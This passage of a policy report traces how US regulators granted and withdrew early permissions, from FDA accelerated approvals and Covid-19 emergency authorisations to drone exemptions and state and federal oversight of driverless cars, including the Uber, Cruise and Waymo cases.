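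The study may also make the drugs look better than they are. OncLive notes that it relied on published results, and companies are more likely to publish good ones. *Exposure to US cancer drugs with lack of confirmed benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and Wang, 2023) separately found a similar withdrawal rate. Of 65 cancer treatments approved from 2009 to 2022, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 15 (23%) because nobody had demonstrated a benefit.

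There was some improvement over the period that Liu and colleagues studied. AACR reports that the time to withdraw a cancer drug that lacked a benefit fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. The time to convert an approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, which could mean either that companies were slower or that the FDA was asking for better evidence.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a preterm birth (before 37 weeks). Its approval rested mainly on one American trial of 463 women, run between 1999 and 2002. In the Makena group, 37% gave birth early, compared with 55% in the placebo group. The trial did not show that fewer babies died or fell ill. Miscarriages, stillbirths and newborn deaths together came to 6.2% with the drug and 7.2% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

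The trial's planners expected 37% of the placebo group to deliver early and hoped Makena would cut this to 25%. Women on Makena delivered early about as often as the planners had expected for the placebo group. The drug looked effective because the placebo group did unusually badly. The FDA still approved Makena on 3 February 2011, judging that later births were reasonably likely to mean healthier babies.

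Before approving Makena, the FDA wanted the confirmatory study to enrol at least 10% of its planned 1,700 women, so that the study would not stall once the drug was on sale. The study began in 2009 but did not finish until 2018. Only 391 of its 1,708 participants were in the United States, while 61% were in Russia and Ukraine. American women who could get the drug from a doctor had little reason to accept a one-in-three chance of a placebo. A patient representative later told the FDA that if Makena were on the market, "I would find a way to get it."

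The study found no benefit on any of the main measures. Serious illness or death affected 5.4% of newborns in the Makena group and 5.2% in the placebo group. Birth came before 35 weeks in 11% of the Makena group and 12% of the placebo group. For birth before 37 weeks, the measure used for the original approval, the figures were 23% and 22%. In October 2019 an FDA advisory committee voted 16 to 0 that the study had failed to verify the expected benefit.

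The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, on 5 October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days after that. The FDA took ten months to grant the request and another fourteen to hold the hearing. Witten (2023) describes disputes over documents and procedure, and a search for committee members with the right expertise, in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*. The Commissioner and the Chief Scientist withdrew the approvals of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023. By then Makena had been on sale for twelve years and had its fifth owner, according to FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). The drug centre wrote in the same document that it would never have approved Makena if it had had the results of both trials in 2011.

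Covis Pharma, Makena's last owner, accepted that the second trial had failed but attributed the failure to the mix of participants. Fewer were at high risk than in the first trial, and only 7% were Black, compared with 59%. Black women in the United States have more preterm births, so Covis argued that withdrawal would take the only approved treatment from those who needed it most. This was the company's best argument, and a patient alliance also made it. But FDA statisticians found that Makena had worked no better for Black women than for others in the first trial, and they found no effect in either group in the second.

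Covis then proposed to keep the drug for a high-risk group it identified from 87 women in the second trial. The company itself called this analysis "hypothesis generating". Dividing the trial's 1,708 participants in enough ways after the results are in will turn up some small group that did well by luck.

None of this proved that Makena was useless. Several committee members pointed out that two trials had produced conflicting results and that no study can rule out every small effect. If the law had required the FDA to prove that the drug did not work, Makena would probably still be on sale. But the agency only had to show that the promised benefit remained unverified. Under the statute, it "may" withdraw a drug in that case but doesn't have to, so Covis could raise other matters, including the risk that pharmacies would mix their own versions and the claim that a new trial would be easier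 if the drug stayed on the market. One committee member, Susan Ellenberg, told the others, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." The committee voted 14 to 1 for removal.

Doctors reacted sooner than the regulator. Witten cites Covis as saying that use of the treatment had fallen by 45% since the failed study was published. But promotion continued during the proceedings, and Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval Reform Target?* asks whether the FDA needs new powers to restrict advertising after a confirmatory study fails. Covis eventually offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily at a later date, but Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, reports that the FDA refused to wait.

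Makena was the first drug with an early approval that the FDA formally forced off the market, according to Fortune (2023), because other companies had given in once the agency made its intentions clear. Citeline's *Makena Follows Avastin's Path With US FDA Hearing On Accelerated Approval Withdrawal* counts only one earlier hearing on withdrawing such an approval, over the cancer drug Avastin, which lost its approval for breast cancer but stayed on sale for other cancers. Covis's resistance showed other companies how much time they could gain by fighting a withdrawal.

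### Aduhelm and the reform of 2022

The FDA made a defensible bet in approving Makena but was slow to accept that it had lost. The dispute over Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, was about whether the agency should have approved it at all. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found slower mental decline at a high dose in one trial but not in the other. An FDA advisory committee voted against the drug in November 2020. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval based instead on Aduhelm's removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease.

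A surrogate measure is useful when nobody yet knows how a drug affects patients. In this case, two trials had already measured that effect, with conflicting results. The FDA relied on the surrogate and approved the drug without resolving the conflict. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the Inspector General's other concerns, including alleged scientific disputes inside the FDA and allegations that the agency had been too close to industry.

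The HHS Inspector General's office later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and in 2025 reported concerns about three. It found that the FDA had approved all three drugs despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisory committee or both. For two of the drugs, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan, which is risky for the same reason as Covis's group of 87 women. Records of some meetings with one company appeared to be missing.

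Aduhelm's commercial failure spared the FDA a repeat of its long fight to withdraw Makena. Medicare decided in 2022 to pay for Aduhelm only for patients in trials, which in effect imposed a cap on users that the FDA's approval had not included. Few people ever took the drug, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024 before the confirmatory study had produced a result.

Congress changed the law in December 2022 through the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory study under way before approval, and companies must report on progress every six months, as RAPS describes. The Act also streamlined the withdrawal of approvals but exempted proceedings that had already begun, so Makena's continued under the old procedure.

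Companies usually delay a confirmatory study because they lose interest once they can sell the drug, and requiring them to start it early addresses this. An early start is not always enough, since Makena's study began two years before approval and still took nine years. The requirement would help more if companies also had to enrol most participants before the drug went on sale.

The evidence on the new withdrawal procedure is limited but encouraging. The FDA has used it to remove Pepaxto, a treatment for multiple myeloma. The agency proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it about seven months later, in February 2024, compared with thirty months for Makena. But Pepaxto was an easier case, because its confirmatory study had suggested that patients who took it died sooner, and its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021. The procedure has not yet been tested on a popular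 drug whose maker is determined to keep it on the market. Lawyers writing in JD Supra expect that companies will still have ample opportunity to propose alternatives before they lose an approval.

### The test for an emergency

Emergency use authorisation requires less evidence than accelerated approval. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify the emergency use of unapproved products. The FDA may then authorise a product for a serious or life-threatening disease if it "may be effective", if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and if no adequate approved alternative is available. The permission lasts until the FDA revokes it or the declaration ends. Applying also takes less work. A commercial manufacturer's request to authorise a Covid-19 test ran to 100 to 200 pages, while an application for full approval would run to about 2,000,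 according to *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The words "may be effective" cover anything from a laboratory result to a large randomised trial. In 2020 the FDA accepted evidence from across that whole range, and the results varied with the evidence it demanded.

### Hydroxychloroquine

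Hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine are old malaria medicines, and doctors also prescribe hydroxychloroquine for lupus. In March 2020 a small study reported that hydroxychloroquine cleared the new coronavirus from patients. Rome testified to Congress that other scientists had found several faults in the study: treated and untreated patients differed from the start, much of the data was missing, and the researchers had left out patients who died or stopped treatment because of side effects. President Trump nevertheless said that hydroxychloroquine, taken with an antibiotic, could be "one of the biggest game changers in the history of medicine".

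On 28 March the FDA authorised both drugs for Covid-19 patients in hospital who could not join a trial. GAO reported in November 2020 that the agency had cited no clinical trial data and had described the clinical evidence as anecdotal, and that the fact sheet for doctors did not mention evidence at all. An internal review, which BuzzFeed News obtained through a lawsuit, described the support as "minimal data", according to BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA's authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020).

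*Cutting Corners on COVID-19 Treatments?* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) summarizes three law professors' argument that the FDA gave in to White House pressure. The internal review does not address that allegation or explain how the agency concluded that the possible benefits outweighed the risks, which leaves the professors' explanation as the most plausible one available.

The FDA had limited the authorisation to patients without access to a trial, which partly protected research. But Citeline's *Missing Data* reports that hardly anyone followed the rules on submitting follow-up data. Hospitals had more urgent work during the epidemic, and no one risked losing the drug by not reporting.

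In early June Britain's RECOVERY trial, which had randomly assigned thousands of hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine or ordinary care, found that the drug did not reduce deaths. On 15 June the FDA revoked the authorisation, citing a randomised trial and reports of heart problems. By then people who took the drugs for lupus and other approved uses had faced shortages. American Oversight, a campaign group, reports that more than 65 million doses were left in the federal stockpile.

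The FDA authorised the antiviral remdesivir in May 2020 based on a placebo-controlled trial and approved it in October. At first it allowed remdesivir only for severe cases, a stricter limit than it had set for the malaria drugs, although it had more evidence for remdesivir. *The evidence base for emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 treatments* (Knowlson and Byrne, 2023) counted eight treatments authorised by the end of May 2021. Four months later, the FDA had approved one of them for some patients and revoked the authorisations of two.

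GAO's main complaint was that the FDA did not always explain its authorisations publicly. The FDA published a memorandum explaining its decision on convalescent plasma, the antibody-bearing part of blood from recovered patients, but published none with its authorisations of the malaria drugs or remdesivir. Officials replied that the law protects some commercial information. GAO answered that if the agency lacked the authority to publish, it should seek it. Doctors who do not know how weak the evidence is may treat an authorisation as a recommendation. Some groups GAO interviewed said this was already happening, and that patients might then refuse to join trials of better treatments.

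### Antibody tests

An antibody test shows whether a person has had an infection in the past. On 16 March 2020 the FDA announced that companies could sell such tests for Covid-19 without an authorisation. A company had to check the accuracy of its own test, notify the FDA and include a statement that the agency had not reviewed it. The law still required an authorisation, but the FDA chose not to enforce the requirement, a practice called enforcement discretion. It did this because researchers needed to know how far the virus had spread and the tests were not meant for diagnosis. The FDA also limited the tests to laboratories with the expertise to judge their quality.

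There was a good argument for moving fast, and the FDA did not want to hold up testing again. In February it had authorised a diagnostic test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, which turned out to be faulty. No other test was available outside the CDC until 29 February, and the virus spread undetected in the meantime.

By the end of April 164 developers had antibody tests on the market, RAPS reports. Some tests performed poorly, and some sellers made false claims about them. Even a low error rate matters when an infection is rare. If 50 people in a thousand have had the virus, and a test is right 95% of the time for both the infected and the uninfected, it will correctly identify about 48 of the infected and give false positives to about 48 others. People with false positives might stop taking precautions because they think they are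 immune.

On 4 May the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten business days. It also stopped relying on the manufacturers' own claims about their tests. The National Cancer Institute assembled 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without, and government scientists ran the companies' tests on them. This was the first time the federal government had evaluated tests itself to inform FDA authorisations.

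Two FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, reviewed the episode in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021. In the extracts published as Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), they call the policy "flawed" and accept that, whatever else drew bad products into the market, "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". By the time of their review, the FDA had removed 225 tests from its public list, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on an import alert. GAO later counted more than 260 removals. The two officials wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have let anyone sell an antibody test without review, even within the limits they had set.

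The FDA had attached a compensating safeguard and a disclosure condition to these tests, but it had no independent check on the companies' accuracy claims. It could have had one from the start at modest cost, since a set of 110 blood samples is small. Shuren and Stenzel recommend that the government prepare the capacity for such testing before the next outbreak.

### The vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines went through the same emergency procedure, but the FDA asked for much more evidence than the statute required. It reasoned that it could accept less risk in a product for healthy people than in a treatment for the dying. Under its October 2020 guidance, a company needed a large late-stage trial showing that the vaccine reduced infection or serious illness by at least 50% compared with a placebo. The company also had to follow participants for a median of at least two months after their last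 dose, whereas an ordinary licence usually requires six months of safety data.

The conditions after authorisation were also stricter. Each company needed a plan to monitor safety actively and a strategy for continuing its trial, and an advisory committee would discuss each vaccine in public. In November Pfizer announced that its vaccine was more than 90% effective in an interim analysis. The FDA authorised it in December 2020 and gave it full approval in August 2021.

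The FDA kept the randomised trial and gave up mainly four months of follow-up and some paperwork. The vaccines are therefore good evidence for shortening the wait once a strong trial has produced results, but not for authorising a product in the hope that it may work. However, GAO noted that the four trials under way in October 2020 enrolled mostly healthy adults who were not pregnant, so their results might not apply to everyone who would later want a vaccine.

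### Why one permission ended in weeks and another in years

The FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorisation about ten days after the RECOVERY result. The law made it easier to act quickly, because an emergency authorisation is valid only while the benefits appear to outweigh the risks, and the FDA can end it with a letter. Makena's owner had a right to a hearing, and the drug stayed on sale until the hearing was over and the FDA had decided. In both cases the product's supporters were supposed to show that it worked, but Makena's patients bore the consequences of the delay while its owner went on collecting revenue.

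Makena's approval also had more defenders than the hydroxychloroquine authorisation. The FDA had issued that authorisation to another government agency, BARDA, which develops medical products for emergencies. No company had built a business on it, and hospital patients with Covid-19 took the drug for only days. Makena was the standard treatment for its condition, with generic competitors, supportive medical organisations and women who believed that it had saved their pregnancies. After twelve years, many people saw withdrawal as the loss of a treatment, although the evidence that it worked was weaker than when it was approved.

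Independent evidence made the largest difference. The RECOVERY trial was independent of hydroxychloroquine's sellers, and it had an answer within three months because it enrolled patients in many hospitals at once. The National Cancer Institute likewise tested antibody kits without waiting for their makers. Makena's confirmatory study, by contrast, was the responsibility of the drug's owners, who could sell it in the meantime. Early access also made that study harder to run in the United States, where the result mattered most.

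Emergency regimes can be slow to correct themselves, as the FDA's handling of Covid-19 tests shows. Laboratories could use certain tests for current infection while awaiting the agency's review. By the end of September 2021 the FDA had authorised 412 Covid-19 tests, but another 370 were in use without review. The agency had decided to accept every request for authorisation, a choice that HHS OIG criticises, and had received more than 3,000, many of them poor. Officials told GAO that the risks of allowing unreviewed tests had begun to outweigh the benefits, yet the agency did not start to phase out the policy until November 2021. No single trial could show whether 370 different tests should stay in use, and no date or event obliged the agency to act. GAO recommended that the FDA decide before the next emergency when it would begin and end such a policy, and the health department agreed.

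## Exemptions and permits for drones and driverless cars, 2012 to 2026

A pedestrian cannot opt out of a driverless car test on a public road the way a patient can refuse to join a drug trial. Because regulators of drones and driverless cars cannot rely on consent, they limit where, when and how the machines operate. Failures are easier to see than in medicine, since a crash is obvious at once, whereas the study that failed to confirm the benefit of the drug Makena took nine years.

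American regulators turned their drone exemptions into a general rule within two years of granting the first one. Doing the same for driverless cars has been harder because federal safety standards cover a car's equipment but not how well its software drives.

### Drone exemptions under section 333

In 2012 a company that wanted to film a house from a small drone had to follow rules meant for aeroplanes. The drone needed an airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its operator needed a pilot's licence. That year, Congress passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which required the FAA to bring civil drones into the national airspace by September 2015. Section 333 of the Act let the Secretary of Transportation allow some flights before the new rules were ready. The Secretary had to consider a drone's size, weight and speed, how close it would fly to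 airports and populated areas, and whether the operator would keep it in sight. If the drone posed no hazard, it could fly without the certificate.

The FAA granted the first exemptions to six film and television companies on 25 September 2014 and soon settled on standard conditions. The drone had to weigh less than 55 pounds and fly in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within the operator's sight. A second person had to help watch it. The drone had to stay at least 500 feet from uninvolved people unless a barrier protected them or they had agreed to be nearer. The operator had to notify other pilots before the flight and report accidents. The exemption usually expired after two years.

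Section 333 did not let the FAA waive the pilot's licence, which another statute required. A wedding photographer with a two-kilogram drone therefore had to learn to fly a crewed aircraft or hire someone who could. The licence tested skills that the job barely required, and it was probably the most expensive condition for a small business.

The FAA had granted 1,000 exemptions by August 2015 and more than 5,000 by the summer of 2016. Most applicants wanted to do similar things, so the agency began to approve routine petitions by citing earlier ones. The Administrative Conference advises agencies to reconsider a rule after repeatedly granting the same waiver, and that advice fits this case well.

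The general rule, Part 107 of the aviation regulations, took effect on 29 August 2016. It kept the limits on weight and height and still required drones to fly in daylight and within sight. It replaced the pilot's licence with a knowledge test and the 500-foot distance with a ban on flying over uninvolved people, and it made the second observer optional. Operators could still apply for a waiver from some of these limits.

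The exemptions gave the FAA experience with thousands of operators, but nearly all of them followed the same conditions, so the FAA could not tell from their records which conditions made the flights safe. It could tolerate that uncertainty because a small drone flown in daylight, away from people, can do only limited damage.

Flights beyond the operator's sight are riskier because nobody on the ground can see an approaching helicopter and steer the drone away from it, but delivery companies need them. More than ten years after Part 107, the FAA still allows these flights only through individual waivers and exemptions. In August 2025 it proposed a general rule, Part 108. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to help emergency services and infrastructure inspectors as well as delivery firms, provided the FAA gets the safety design right. Congress set a deadline of 7 December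 2026 for the final version. According to Gayed (2026), in *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*, the White House office that reviews regulations had held it for 143 days by the end of November. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that it was still under review on 3 December.

### What a federal vehicle exemption covers

American carmakers certify that their own new models meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. They can sell the cars without government approval, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lights and airbags, but not whether software can drive. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, could therefore add its system to ordinary cars without a federal exemption. A company needs an exemption only if it leaves out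 something a standard requires, such as a brake pedal.

The exemption process is in Part 555 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers only vehicles, unlike later proposals to waive federal rules for any AI product. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds for an exemption. A small manufacturer may apply because of economic hardship. Any manufacturer may apply to develop a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, or by showing that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. Before granting any exemption, NHTSA must ask for public comment and find that the exemption serves the public interest.

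A hardship exemption can last up to three years, and other exemptions up to two. A company with one of the other exemptions may deploy no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12-month period. When an exemption expires, the company can no longer build exempt vehicles, but existing ones can stay on the road and remain subject to the exemption's conditions for as long as the vehicles last. If the company applies for renewal at least 60 days before the expiry date, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

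### Nuro's delivery vehicle

In October 2018 Nuro, a Californian start-up, asked NHTSA to exempt the R2X, a small electric delivery vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. The rules for low-speed vehicles required mirrors, a windshield of approved glass and a rear camera display that switches off soon after the driver stops reversing. NHTSA approved the request in February 2020.

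NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) explains how the agency applied the safety test. It compared the R2X with a hypothetical version that had the equipment the real one lacked. Both would run the same software and carry nobody, so there would be no driver to use the mirrors or passenger for the approved glass to protect. NHTSA concluded that the exempt version was at least as safe.

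This reasoning is sound, but it leaves out the main danger to a pedestrian, that the software might drive badly. A vehicle that drove badly would still pass the test if the vehicle it was compared with drove just as badly. The mirror rule fitted the R2X poorly, but NHTSA had no standard at all for automated driving, and it said that the vehicle's driving performance did not need to be part of the safety finding.

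NHTSA dealt with the missing standard by attaching conditions to Nuro's exemption. The company had to report any crash within 24 hours and send detailed data within another seven days. If the software had been driving, the data had to include a timeline of the last 30 seconds, showing what the sensors recorded, how the software classified the objects around it and what the vehicle did. This would let investigators work out why the vehicle had failed without relying on the company's summary.

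Every 90 days, Nuro also had to report its mileage, significant software changes and any traffic violations. The reports covered near misses too, including hard braking, unexpected encounters with people and times when a remote operator took over. Crashes are rare in a small fleet, so near misses can give a regulator evidence much sooner.

Nuro had to keep ownership of its vehicles and be able to stop every one remotely. After a cyberattack that could affect safety, it had to halt the whole fleet and get NHTSA's approval before restarting. Nuro could recall its entire fleet by sending a command, unlike Richardson-Merrell, which had lost track of thalidomide after handing it to doctors.

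Nuro's exemption allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years and lapsed in February 2022. The company built only a small fleet and in 2024 turned to licensing its software to other companies. The exemption's conditions were good, but so few vehicles could not provide much evidence about how the software would perform at scale.

### Zoox asks and Tesla certifies

General Motors' driverless-car company, Cruise, sought a similar exemption for a shuttle called the Origin but never received one, according to InsideEVs. Amazon's Zoox instead began by certifying, in 2022, that its robotaxi met the federal standards, although the vehicle had no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an investigation the following year.

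The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and required it to remove its claims of compliance. The agency had just opened the exemption programme to American-built vehicles. NHTSA's letter covered only the vehicles on an attached list and barred Zoox from selling them or charging for rides. The ban on fares resembles the FDA's restrictions on charging for investigational drugs.

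Zoox then applied under Part 555. NHTSA (2026) took public comments until 10 April and granted a two-year exemption that took effect on 31 July 2026. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and windshield wipers. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year and charge for rides if state and local authorities agree. In California it still needs permits from two agencies.

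Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) describes the main conditions of the exemption. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where it operates. It may not sell the vehicles to the public. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency could withdraw the exemption over major safety issues.

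Zoox had 105 vehicles when it won the exemption. The annual cap is more than twenty times that number, so it will not limit the company for some time. The main constraint is a new document called an operational authorisation, which specifies where and how the vehicles may run. Under NHTSA's guidance, a company can start with a narrow authorisation and ask for a wider one as its software improves.

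NHTSA can adjust a condition without reopening the whole exemption, which suits software that changes every few weeks. But while the public can comment on the original application, the guidance provides only for publication of later authorisations. NHTSA also plans to discuss the conditions with the applicant beforehand, which gives the company more influence than other road users have.

The fleet's recent record shows why the conditions matter. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and firefighters. Zoox then recalled all 105 vehicles to update software that might not detect heavy smoke. None of the eight standards in its exemption covers smoke at a fire.

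NHTSA announced other changes with the Zoox decision. *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA is also rewriting its equipment standards and says individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" afterwards. If it finishes the equipment rules before it has a standard for driving, companies will no longer need exemptions, and the agency will lose the conditions attached to them.

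An interim final rule lets an exemption cover vehicles that a company has already built. Zoox and others can now save money by continuing to use existing vehicles. They can also build a fleet before NHTSA decides whether to grant an exemption, which may make it harder for the agency to refuse.

Tesla did not ask for an exemption for its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service with a few Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, after certifying that the vehicles met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine how far Tesla relied on the view that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

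Tesla's self-certification of the Cybercab is arguably legitimate. Manufacturers normally certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026). But the old standards remain in force until the agency finishes replacing them (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026). If Tesla's certification is valid, it can deploy the Cybercab with no federal cap, special conditions or expiry date, while Zoox must accept all three for a similar vehicle. Other companies would then have little reason to apply for an exemption.

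### Arizona, California and the death in Tempe

Federal law leaves driver licensing to the states, so states decide whether software may drive on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in stages. Since 2014, companies have been able to get a permit to test with a trained driver behind the wheel. A company with this permit must carry $5 million of insurance or an equivalent bond, report collisions within ten days, and publish a yearly count of the times the driver took over or the software disengaged.

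In 2018 California added a permit for testing with nobody in the driver's seat. To get one, a company needs a remote link to the car and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the car. A third permit, for deployment, lets a company offer the cars to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

The stages resemble the phases of a drug trial, but the evidence at each one is weaker. Companies decide when a driver should take over, so a cautious company can report more takeovers than a reckless one. The counts also depend on which roads a company chooses, since drivers rarely need to take over on empty suburban streets.

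Arizona had no such permits. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support tests of self-driving cars. Uber started testing in San Francisco in December 2016 without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person sat behind the wheel. California's DMV cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took its cars to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed it with "open arms and wide open roads".

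On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

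The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking, and had relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control. The driver was watching a television show on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

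The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. In late 2017 the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it did little to check whether the remaining driver was paying attention. People quickly become bored supervising a machine that usually works, so a human supervisor is a weak compensating safeguard unless somebody also checks on the supervisor.

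The board also named Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It recommended that the state require every company to apply before testing, with a plan for managing risk and keeping drivers attentive, and that independent experts review each application. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes in automated mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In most of them, another vehicle had struck Uber's. Arizona had no special rule requiring Uber to report the crashes, and no permit to review.

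California's rules might not have saved Herzberg, because they also allowed a single test driver and the DMV did not examine companies' software. But they would have given officials regular collision reports and a permit they could suspend. Without such a permit, Ducey had to improvise, and he ordered Uber to stop testing eight days after the crash. Local prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

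NHTSA introduced mandatory crash reporting in June 2021 through a Standing General Order, which applies whether or not a vehicle has an exemption. Companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and update the report within ten days. In 2025 the agency extended the first deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. The order gives regulators a national list of crashes, but companies do not have to report the miles they drive, so regulators cannot compare companies' crash rates from the list alone.

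### What Cruise left out

In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and the company agreed.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

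Driverless cars in trouble pull over as a standard safeguard, because stopping in traffic can cause another crash. In this case pulling over made the injuries worse, whereas a human driver would have got out to look before moving the car.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met NHTSA the day after the crash. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video to officials and let them draw their own conclusions. Internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and the representatives did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA and showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began.

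California's DMV says that the video it saw on 3 October stopped when the car first came to a halt. It learned about the rest from another agency and obtained the full recording on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video, but its own investigators accepted that the internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly.

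Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

The fines came later and were small. California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

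Quinn Emanuel attributed the omissions to poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. The later admission to prosecutors suggests that account was too generous. The fines could hardly have deterred a company spending so much. The DMV's suspension did far more damage because Cruise could not earn money from driverless rides in its home city without a permit.

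The DMV needed an accurate account of the crash to use that power, but it did not have the full recording for ten days, while Cruise's cars kept driving with the same software. Officials would not have depended on a video call if California had required companies to submit the complete recording and sensor data after an injury, as NHTSA required detailed crash data from Nuro.

### Waymo's crash record

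Waymo now has much more evidence about its safety than Cruise had. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. The company calculated that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

Waymo's researchers described the method in a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, when the total was 56.7 million miles. They took data on Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. They adjusted the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo drives, since cars in busy districts meet more hazards. They counted every crash in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

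The police records need adjusting because people do not report every crash, while Waymo must report its own. The researchers used a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. If the latest figure also includes this adjustment, removing it entirely would still leave Waymo with about 74% fewer injury crashes, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were quite wrong.

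The company chose the method and analysed its own record, which is a reason for caution. But other studies have reached similar results. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, using insurance claims instead of police reports, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found Waymo's cars much safer than human drivers, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

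The comparison has other limits. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern braking systems, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably, since American drivers would average only about three deaths in 270 million miles. The 2025 article covered only surface streets. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so it has much less experience at speeds where a mistake is more likely to be fatal.

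### California's freeway order

On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). On Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

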